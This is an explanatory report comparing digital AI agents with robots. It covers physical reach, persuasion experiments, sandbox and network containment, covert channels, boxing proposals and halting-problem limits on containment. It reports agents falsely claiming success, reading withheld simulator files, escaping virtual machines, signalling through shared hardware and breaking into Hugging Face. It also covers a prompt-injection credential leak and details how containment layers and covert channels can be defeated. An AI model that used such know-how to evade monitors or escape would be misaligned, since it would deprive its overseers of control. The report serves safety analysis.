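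Real robots are often slower than this. *SEAR* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested language-model agents that write control programs for robots, try them out and save what works, using 330 simulated tasks and five tasks on a physical two-armed robot. On the physical robot, a finished program took a median of 3.8 minutes per attempt. When the model chose the movements live, an attempt took 12.8 minutes. At those speeds, 10,000 attempts would take about 26 days with a finished program and 89 days with live control.

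*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares digital and physical learning on several of the properties below. This report adds copying and force.

| Property | Digital system | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of trials | Many at once, as fast as the computers allow | One at a time per body, at the speed of the movement |
| Resets | Usually restarts from a saved state | A person or the robot puts everything back |
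| Reversibility | Backups restore files but cannot unsend a payment | Backups restore software but cannot mend a broken object |
| Copying | Software, wherever suitable computers are available | Software, but somebody has to build each new body |
| Observability | Can often read the exact result from a file | Has to infer the result from sensors |
| Maximum force | None of its own | Set by its motors and weight |

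Resets cause problems beyond the time they take. The agents in SEAR had to learn how to undo each task, for example by taking a banana back out of a bowl. They could practise each task for up to 12 hours, but practice ended early after ten successes in a row, except in block stacking. The agents rarely gave themselves difficult starting positions. When Claude Opus 5 practised pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of its 64 starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 starts that a human operator set up for the test. Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs passed all ten of the operator's tests, and two passed only four.

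Practice also wore through the robot's gripper pads. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Improves the Robot?* that a failed trial can injure people who share the workspace, so a robot cannot rely on the low-risk trial and error available to software. They found no study that demonstrates a robot getting better at improving itself, as they define it, and Luo and colleagues found none that isolates such an effect.

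A digital system's mistakes are easier to undo than a robot's, especially during practice. A coding agent in a sandbox can delete the billing program a thousand times, and the operator can restore it every time. Once the agent works on the live system, a mistaken payment may be as hard to undo as damage to a parcel.

### Knowing whether an attempt worked

A learner also needs to know which attempts succeeded. In one part of SEAR, the agents practised in simulation without an outside judge and had to write their own checks. An agent running Opus 5 wrote a check for whether it had placed an object correctly and tested the check on sixteen attempts. Only three were failures, and in all three nothing had moved, so the check was never tested on an object that ended up in the wrong place.

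The check passed 699 later attempts, and 91% of those passes were wrong. The program also used the check to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent saved the check's verdict in its memory as a fact, and it carried over to every later session. This run scored 4.6% overall, while two runs with the same setup but without that check scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Wang and colleagues note that identical setups often produce very different scores, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

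According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of such checks, developers use them to choose training data, rank control programs, reward a learning robot and decide whether an action may go ahead. An error of this kind can therefore corrupt all four uses, and in each case the result looks correct.

Agents also miss failures they could have seen. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that operate robots, Claude Code claimed success in 82% of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 71%. On a subset of the tasks, a fresh model looked only at the final camera images the agents had already received and caught 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

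In other cases the check measures the wrong thing. *RoboDx* (2026) used an automatic check on repairs to faulty robot software. The check correctly rejected all 1,480 bad repairs in its main validation. In a further test, however, it passed a robot that was still spinning on the spot when it should have stopped at its goal, because the check read only forward speed.

Digital systems can also count a failure as a success. *PreAct* (2026) describes a stored program that fills in a form for a new contact, presses Save and reports success, even though a leftover entry has caused the name to be blank and the phone has saved nothing. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a self-improving system for detecting fake medical images, a five-character error in the scoring code let every proposed change pass throughout a batch of runs.

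Still, a better digital check is often easy to write. For example, a program can look in the contact list to see whether the phone saved the contact. A robot has no similar record to check whether its grip on a banana is firm.

### How designers limit a robot's harm

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization published new editions of its two parts in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tools and fences.

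As Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots*, Part 1 now has a special class for weak robots. A Class I robot has to meet three conditions:

- its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms;
- its tool point moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second;
- it pushes with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

The limits apply to what the machine could do with all its software limits and safety functions switched off, so the arm cannot exceed them whatever program controls it. According to the research behind the standard, 50 newtons is below the pain threshold of every body part tested. Ten kilograms moving at 250 millimetres per second has about as much energy as an apple falling 30 centimetres.

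Most industrial robots are stronger and belong to Class II. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the protections that Part 2 requires in an installation, including an emergency stop and a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. Fences or other guards keep people out of the robot's space. If people and robots share a space, limits on force and pressure are meant to prevent injuries from contact.

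Engineers also rate how reliably these protections work. Ferraro and colleagues give one accepted level for Class II safety functions as fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in about 250 years of continuous operation.

The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover a robot in someone's home. Some of its limits on movement may also depend on software, since ISO (2025) includes software-based limits in Part 1 alongside mechanical ones. ANSI, the American standards body, reports that the new edition adds cybersecurity requirements. A software limit is a rule enforced by a program, so unlike a steel stop, it may fail if an attacker can change that program.

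A Class I rating also doesn't cover the robot's tool. An arm too weak to hurt anyone with an empty gripper could still cut someone if it held a knife, so the company that installs the robot has to assess the risks of the arm and tool together.

### Why a digital agent has no such rating

Nobody can give a digital agent a similar rating by testing the agent alone, because the harm it can do depends on its permissions and on what other people have connected to the machine. For example, a command that deletes a table of customers causes no harm on a test server, but the same command may ruin a company if the agent runs it on the live database.

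A company can limit those permissions, for example by capping refunds at $500 a day. The cap belongs to the account, so it no longer applies if the agent gets into another account that has no cap. This makes it more like a fence around a robot than a force rating, since a Class I arm stays weak wherever someone installs it.

A robot's rated physical limits do not cap the harm it can do through other machines. In SEAR, a robot hand learned to type digits on a keypad at more than five keys per second. If the keypad authorised payments, limiting the force of the fingers would not limit the size of the payments.

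### Cases between software and robots

Suppose a model in a data centre controls the warehouse arm. The arm's strength and speed still limit what the model can do through it, but the model may also be able to control other arms or send emails. If someone cuts the connection, the model loses the arm but keeps running.

Live control can improve a robot's performance, but it takes longer. When GPT-6 Astra controlled SEAR's physical robot live, it scored 88%, compared with 41% for the programs it had written in advance. This comparison is based on one practice run and only five live tests per task. Claude Fable 5.1 did about equally well either way, mainly because it wrote scripts to do most of the live work.

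A simulated robot is a digital system whose limits imitate those of a body. It may be unable to lift a simulated crate, but the crate's weight is only a number in a program. Wang and colleagues tried to keep certain information from their agents, but some agents obtained the shapes of objects by reading the simulator's files. A robot in a kitchen has no such files, so it has to measure a banana's shape with its sensors.

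Skills learned in simulation also transfer poorly. Opus 5's programs scored 88% on new starting positions for tasks it had practised, but only 29% on new tasks in a different simulator. A simulated robot has no physical effect until someone loads its program onto a real robot, where it may not work well.

A fleet of robots that shares one learned model has features of both a digital system and a robot. A thousand delivery robots can make 10,000 attempts in five minutes, and each can use what the others have learned. They can also share an error. If the fleet adopted a check like the one that was wrong 91% of the time, every robot might keep abandoning parcels that the check had wrongly marked as delivered.

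Each robot in the fleet is still limited in speed and force, but the fleet's total effect grows with the number of robots. For example, a thousand weak robots could block a thousand doorways. Sharing is harder between different kinds of robots because, as Luo and colleagues point out, their coordinates, timing, sensors and range of movement must be compatible.

### Physical effects without a body

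In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is no separate digital world, because everything digital runs on physical equipment. They argue that even an AI with no interest in the physical world for its own sake would want matter and energy to build more computers and keep them cool. They compare this with mining, since people have no instinct to go deep underground but dig enormous pits to get metal.

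This argument gives an AI a reason to affect the physical world but does not show that it can. A system without a body needs an intermediary to do so.

The coding agent could use people, for example by asking a technician to replace a disk or paying a freelancer to collect a package. Helpers who see only one small part of a plan may not know its purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". That assumes the AI already knows what to tell them, or can wait while they run experiments that may fail.

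Machinery offers another route, since many pumps, heating systems, vehicles and robots take commands over a network. If Anyone Builds It argues that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, so a capable AI could get more out of existing machines. SEAR gives this some support. Wang and colleagues examined all 116 failures and partial failures in the physical robot tests and found no task that was physically impossible. In 87 of them, the program stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent itself had chosen. Fable 5.1, for example, treated 0.49 metres as the arm's maximum reach, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended it to 0.56 metres.

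Better software would remove many such failures, but it would not make an arm stronger than its motors allow. An agent that takes over a Class I robot can still exert only 50 newtons. A Class II robot is more dangerous, especially if the agent can also alter its safety functions.

An agent with money can also buy goods and hire services through ordinary websites. It might order computers, rent a storage unit and book a courier. To do this, it needs a working payment account, a seller who accepts the order and usually someone to unpack and connect what arrives.

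These routes are only as fast as the people and machines involved. If a plan needs ten two-day deliveries and the agent cannot place an order until the previous one has arrived, the plan takes at least 20 days. Running a thousand copies of the agent does not shorten it, though copies do help if the orders are independent, because the orders can then all arrive on the same day.

### An experiment on persuasion

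How far an AI can act through people depends on how well it can persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far, with four experiments, 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities released it in June 2026 and have since updated it.

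In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on British policy, from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

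The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters, and most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected workers were the best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had weeks to prepare. The canvassers had typically already had about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
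|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The coached debaters spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but the coaching did not significantly improve their results.

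The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were poor at noticing which persuaders made false claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

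This supports the Capability premise, because an AI can persuade better than an expert without being the better debater. It only needs to produce more arguments in the same time, and software can produce them faster than people can.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

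Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 to divide, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

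Giving away part of a small bonus is also very different from breaking an employer's rules for a stranger. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their time, whereas most people can ignore a message. Hackenburg and colleagues write that great persuasive skill "does not imply limitless reach", since an AI still has to get onto the platforms where people talk and then hold their attention. The study also leaves out trusted friends and colleagues, who may be more persuasive than any stranger.

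An agent can find help even if most people would refuse. If one person in 10,000 would agree to an odd request, an agent that asks 50,000 people can expect five helpers. But if one person in 100 reports the request, the agent can also expect 500 reports. Mass persuasion therefore works best for requests that look ordinary, such as a paid errand.

### "Just unplug it"

Critics often reply that people can just unplug the machine. Every route to a physical effect needs time, cooperation and working hardware, and people can withhold the last two. A technician can refuse, a seller can cancel an order and a factory can disconnect its pumps. The claim that no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure supports their reply, because a system that depends on physical computers stops when they lose power.

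Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI is not really trapped on its owner's servers if it can reach users or the internet, because it can get help from outside. For example, people might keep it running or give it somewhere else to run.

Unplugging works well in simple cases. If the coding agent runs on one computer and the user sees it deleting files, closing the program stops it. A robot's emergency stop works in much the same way, and anyone nearby can see the arm moving when it shouldn't.

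The user of a digital agent may not notice when it fails. The agents in RUIBench reported success after most of their failures. These false reports were probably mistakes, but a user who relied on them would have had no reason to intervene. An agent might also persuade the person who can shut it down to leave it running.

Operators also have to find every copy. If they have a 95% chance of finding and stopping each of 20 copies, and the chances are independent, they have only a 36% chance of stopping them all. This is a greater worry with small models, because large ones need several accelerators and are harder to hide.

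Switching off a digital system may also be expensive. Stopping the warehouse robot halts one belt, but a company that has handed its billing, email and stock control to an agent may lose a day's business by disconnecting it. The people responsible may wait until they are sure something is wrong, which gives the agent more time to act.

Disconnecting an agent does not cancel what it has already started. When a warehouse worker presses a robot arm's emergency stop, the arm halts and the parcel stays where it is. If the user shuts down the coding agent after it has ordered goods and hired someone to collect them, the courier will still deliver the goods and the person it hired will still turn up, unless somebody finds and cancels the orders.

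## How containment measures limit reach

Containment reduces what a system can affect before anything goes wrong, whereas an emergency stop helps only afterwards. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described confinement as a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, rather than a property of the program itself.

### What each layer removes

To limit the agent that repairs its billing program, the company can start with process isolation. An operating system runs each program as a separate process with its own memory, and a process must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact another machine. A sandbox adds rules about which requests the kernel grants. Krzyzanowski's *Application Sandboxing* (2020) explains that sandboxes are also useful for running other untrusted software, such as games from unknown developers. A sandboxed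 agent can edit the billing folder but can't touch the user's other files or programs. But all the processes on a computer share one kernel, so a fault in it may expose everything on the machine.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software, including the kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the imitation. To affect the real computer, it must also get past the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot hold a model with strong hacking skills, because the virtual machine contains too much code that might have faults, and even a harmless feature such as a display adds more.

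Neither layer limits what the agent does over the internet if the company leaves the connection open. Network restrictions remove links between machines, like the link from Build to Database in the seven-machine example. They often use an allowlist, which names the addresses the agent may contact. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that an allowlist grants more than it seems to, because an agent that can contact an address can use every function there, including any that accepts uploads. Anthropic learned this when a researcher showed that files could be sent out through an approved address. In an internal exercise, a misleading prompt led Claude to send an employee's credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on files could have prevented this, since the request seemed to come from the user.

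Permissions govern what the agent can do on the machines it can still contact. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of a gym agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. It also recommends that permissions only narrow when one agent delegates a task to another. Permissions can also expire. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a single-session token that can be cancelled separately. If an intruder steals a token that lasts an hour and the company takes ten days to notice, as a typical company does, the token will have been useless for more than 99% of that time.

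Quotas limit how much the agent can spend or use. If the company considers a loss of $1 million serious, a $500 daily cap on refunds keeps the agent below that for about five and a half years. But an agent that got into 100 accounts, each with its own cap, could pay out $1 million in 20 days, so the company also needs a cap on the total. Computing budgets work the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the Zero Energy network cost $168, so a $50 budget would have ended a typical run early. But if computing costs fell by three-quarters each year, the same run would fit within that budget in less than a year. Quotas also do little to prevent harm that is quick and cheap to cause, such as deleting a database.

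With simulated services, the agent keeps its tools but they have no real effect. For example, it can issue refunds through an imitation of the payment system, and nobody receives any money. This is useful for training and testing, but an agent that has to refund real customers needs access to the real payment system.

An air gap removes every network link, regardless of faults in the software. The agent can still influence its operators, as Bengio warned, and it can affect the outside world through anything they carry away from the machine. If the company installs the repaired billing program on its live system, it also installs the agent's edits.

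These measures also differ in how firmly they hold. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of the software company Coder, describes a scale that gives a sandbox 0 to 4 points for the strength of each layer:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the program can ignore the limit.
- 2: the program cannot bypass the limit from inside, but an operator could change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it applies.
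- 4: the limit is part of the system's structure.

A rule in a prompt scores 0 on the article's scale. The article argues that good configuration would have made this year's best-known escape unfold very differently. Its author has a commercial interest in the subject, but the scale is useful because people use the word "sandbox" for systems at every level. A high score doesn't mean that a limit is in the right place, because an allowlist that the agent can't alter may still include an address that accepts uploads.

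### The confinement problem

Lampson was concerned with leaks. A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data, and the program's owner would like to see that data. The confinement problem is how to let the program run while making sure that it can't pass information to anyone except the customer. He found three kinds of channel through which data might escape:

- Storage channels are places where one program can write and another can read, such as a temporary file.
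- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill for its services.
- Covert channels are features of the system that nobody meant to carry information, such as how busy the program keeps the computer.

A program could send data through a covert channel by alternating between heavy and light work, while another program on the same computer detects the slowdowns and reads them as ones and zeros. Many writers also count hidden uses of storage as covert channels.

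The simplest solution is total isolation, in which a confined program uses no other program. Lampson calls this impractical, because even a routine request to the operating system can leak information. He proposes letting a confined program call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. The customer using the program must also be able to decide what goes into every legitimate and covert channel, and the operating system must enforce the decision, for example by slowing the program down so that its workload reveals nothing. Enforcement can be inefficient, and a more efficient option is to accept some leakage but limit how many bits can escape per second.

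Whether a slow leak matters depends on the size of the secret. A channel that carries one bit per second leaks 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes. The table assumes eight bits per character and one byte per model parameter.

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password of 16 characters | 128 | 2 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | 7 hours | 24 seconds |
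| List of 100,000 customers, 100 characters each | 80 million | 2.5 years | 22 hours |
| Model with a trillion parameters | 8 trillion | Over 250,000 years | Over 250 years |

A limit of one bit per second therefore protects the model well but barely protects the password. To keep the whole password from leaking within a year, the company would have to limit the channel to less than about one bit every three days.

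Noise doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent sends one signal per second, and the receiver misreads each signal with probability *p*. Information theory gives the most that the channel can reliably carry, in bits per second, as

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.5, the receiver is only guessing and the capacity is zero. At 0.45, the receiver does hardly better than guessing, but the capacity is still about 0.007 bits per second, enough to get the password through in about five hours with ideal coding. Keeping the password out of the sandbox is much safer, because an agent can't leak a password it has never had.

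A covert channel also needs a receiver that knows what to look for, which could be another AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents testing the company's defences found a way to signal each other through shared hardware. Such a channel carries only information, so the agents could use it to coordinate or pass a password, but it would not by itself let either of them issue a refund.

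Lampson also requires a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next. Otherwise the program could collect a customer's data and hand it over when its owner called. This is a serious difficulty for a self-learning system, which has to keep something from its experience. The company can erase the coding agent's files after every session, but would then lose the notes and stored skills that made the agent better. If it keeps them, it also keeps anything harmful they contain. Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction in an agent's saved memory loads again every time the agent starts.

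### How layers combine

Operators combine layers because any one of them may fail. Suppose the company uses three, each of which fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. But suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that defeats every layer at once, such as an exposed administrator's password that controls them all. The total chance of failure is then

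0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

which is about a thousand times higher.

| Number of layers | Chance of failure if layers are independent | Chance of failure with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

With the shared fault, the third layer adds little and the fourth almost nothing. The company would do better to remove the shared password.

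The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that every attempt starts from the beginning. If the agent has a one-in-100 chance of passing a layer on each try, and can stay there while it works on the next, it needs about 100 tries per layer, or 300 for all three, rather than a million. Resetting the sandbox after each attempt would erase this progress. When Claude runs code on claude.ai, for example, its files last for only one session.

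Long tasks make such resets harder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. However, more attempts won't get an agent past a layer that has no fault the agent can find.

### From boxing to nuclear safety

Writers on advanced AI often call containment "boxing", and many have doubted that it would work. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that confinement was impractical. He imagined a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its keepers, with years of its own time to devise advice that would lead them to free it. At that speed, an AI would do a year's thinking in about half a minute.

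Other writers proposed limiting how much information the AI could send out. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. If it can answer only yes or no, each answer carries at most one bit, so a thousand answers carry at most a thousand bits. Limiting the capacity of a covert channel works the same way. The limit would prevent the oracle from sending out a copy of itself, but one misleading "yes" could still cause a disaster if people acted on it.

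In 2016 James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy treated boxing as a problem in engineering in *The AGI Containment Problem*, where AGI means an AI with roughly human abilities across most fields. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, describes their design as a preliminary model that combined isolation with circuit breakers. In a later paper, the three divided containment into seven problems:

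- working out which threats to defend against;
- balancing security against usefulness;
- choosing concrete mechanisms;
- controlling sensitive information;
- allowing for human behaviour;
- setting tripwires that reveal misbehaviour;
- making sure that a failure is gradual.

According to Turchin, Yampolskiy distinguishes heavy containment, which is meant to hold a superintelligence, from light containment, which works only for limited AI. Because resources are limited, sensible researchers will probably settle for something in between.

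Turchin bases his model on nuclear power. Reactor operators mainly try to keep the chain reaction at a safe level, because the building around it gives much weaker protection once the reaction is out of control. He compares the chain reaction to an AI that keeps improving itself, and he proposes four levels of defence.

| Level | In a nuclear plant | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A design that is safe without intervention | A design that fails safely |
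| 2 | Detectors and rods that stop the reaction | Limits on ability and self-improvement, with circuit breakers |
| 3 | Barriers around the reactor | Isolation from the outside world |
| 4 | Measures outside the plant, such as an exclusion zone | Ways of stopping an AI that has escaped |

He lists more than 50 measures and thinks that together they would probably contain an AI of human ability, but perhaps not a superintelligence. He describes the measures as independent of one another. That is a demanding assumption, because many of them might well depend on the same staff, suppliers and computers, so a single fault could disable several at once.

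Turchin expects any containment to fail eventually, so he recommends using a powerful AI only a limited number of times. If each use has a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

It falls to 37% for 10,000 uses and to less than 0.005% for 100,000. That risk per use might suit an oracle that answers a few important questions. A commercial coding agent with many customers could pass 100,000 uses in a day, so its makers would need a far lower risk per use. His emphasis on preventing self-improvement also limits how well his model applies to self-learning systems. Such a system could keep some ability to learn under that rule, but its makers would have to stop the learning before it became dangerous, and they may not know when that is.

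### What the laboratories do

Current practice is closest to Turchin's third level. Anthropic isolates agents differently in each of its three main agent products. It says the amount of isolation should depend partly on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

| Product | Isolation | What the agent can reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from the current session and any connected services | No lasting workspace or access to the user's own files |
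| Claude Code | An operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the workspace for writing, and no network by default | The user has to understand requests for exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders that the user selects and any connected services | The virtual machine takes longer to start and hides the agent's work from security software |

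Claude Cowork also lets users choose whether the agent can only read the files in a folder, read and change them, or read and change but not delete them. Anthropic reports that standard components such as the hypervisor have been reliable, while its own software for controlling network traffic has failed. That is a reason to prefer well-tested parts, though layers that all come from one supplier might share a fault.

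OpenAI tightened its containment after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a design in which taking over one program or supporting service is not enough for an attacker to reach the internet or another internal network. The company also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of permanent permissions, two changes that address the problem of shared faults.

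On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their three parts as alignment training (teaching a model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. For containment, OpenAI recommends using partly trained versions of its newest models to attack the sandboxes, the systems around them and every service the model might interact with, including the stored copy of the web it learns from.

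The guidelines also discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers rely on them in fields such as nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those fields, since each new level of ability adds complexity. One difficulty is the amount of testing needed. If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the company can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about one in 333. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million failed attacks, and even then the result might not apply to a more capable model.

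In October, OpenAI announced that it had taken its most advanced models off the live internet during training. Agents get browsers and other tools, but these work only in an "offline world" of saved web pages. According to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), agents that attacked this environment found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. This leaves open the possibility of routes that are harder to use or easier to detect. The agents did find ways out of virtual machines, and OpenAI says it used these findings to strengthen its defences. The statement suggests that the outer layers of containment remained useful even when an inner one failed.

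OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three containment measures. Sandboxes restrict what the model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a service they shared, and that these instructions changed what the other agents did (quoted in Willison, 2026). He compares this to a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, and argues that the same conditions exist among personal assistants that exchange emails and shared documents.

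Green's example shows why operators can't assess each sandbox separately. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, neither can email the records alone. If they can exchange messages, they can do it together. Operators have to assess connected agents as if they were a single agent with all their permissions. Isolating each agent better doesn't reduce their combined reach unless it also cuts the connection, which ordinary assistants need to do their work.

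### What containment costs

Every restriction blocks some useful work along with the dangerous actions. Without network access, the coding agent can't download the libraries it needs. If it can read the customer database but not change it, it can find a mistaken bill but can't correct it. Anthropic originally ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, and the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The company then moved the agent's main program out, so that only the code the agent executes still runs in the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, but the change shows that practical problems can lead developers to move a containment boundary.

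A firm limit can also make an agent more useful, because a company can let it work unsupervised for longer if the worst it can do is damage one folder. Claude Code used to ask for approval before most actions, and users approved about 93% of the requests, paying less attention as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could work without asking, and requests fell by 84%.

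Containment is a heavier burden for laboratories that train advanced models. OpenAI says that its new standards have been very expensive and have delayed its research. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He also doubted that the safety benefits would justify this burden for a company that did it alone. The same article cites an OpenAI security engineer who wrote that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. OpenAI's later approach avoids part of Adler's objection by giving models a stored copy of the internet instead of live access.

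Commercial pressure works against tight containment. Anthropic says that in mid-2025 it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. A year later such access was routine because it made developers more productive. The company still withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it judged the model could do too much damage. OpenAI relies most heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. After release, customers want the model to use their accounts and files, so safety has to depend more on alignment and controls on the wider system.

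If a system keeps learning after release, containment can also cut it off from the data it learns from. In an announcement quoted by Engadget, OpenAI said that models do not need the live internet for training or for "most evaluation". Saved pages are enough to practise searching and browsing, but they don't show how people react to something new, and they gradually go out of date. The company with the billing program could send its agent a fresh copy of the payment records every night over a one-way connection. The agent would then learn from real payments without being able to send anything back. But it could learn how customers respond to a bill it had changed only if someone sent them the new bill.

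## Whether containment can be guaranteed

Some writers argue that mathematics rules out reliable containment of a sufficiently general AI, however well people build the barriers. If they are right, the Containment premise holds in principle. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known version of this argument, based on a 1936 result about which programs eventually stop.

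### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. One that counts from 1 to 100 halts, while one that searches the odd numbers for an even number runs forever. Nobody knows whether some other programs halt. One example goes through the odd numbers and stops at the first one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Mathematicians have looked for such a number for centuries without finding one or proving that none exists.

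Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose Halt(*P*, *I*) always tells us correctly, in finite time, whether program *P* halts on input *I*.
2. Use it to build another program, Contrary. Given a program *P*, Contrary asks Halt whether *P* halts when its input is its own code. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
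3. Run Contrary on its own code. If it halts, Halt must have answered no, which was wrong. If it runs forever, Halt must have answered yes, which was also wrong.

So Halt cannot exist.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm detector, Harm(*R*, *D*), which reports whether running program *R* on data *D* would harm people. A controller would block the program if so and run it otherwise. They show that the detector would solve the halting problem.

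1. Suppose Harm is always right.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. *T* only calculates, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* finishes, carries out an action known to harm people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise it does not.
5. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether *T* halts.
6. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

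For example, suppose *T* is the search through the odd numbers and the harmful action is deleting a hospital's records. A perfect harm detector would then settle the centuries-old question about odd numbers.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program could simulate any other program and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. The controller would then have to determine whether programs like HaltHarm cause harm, which it cannot always do.

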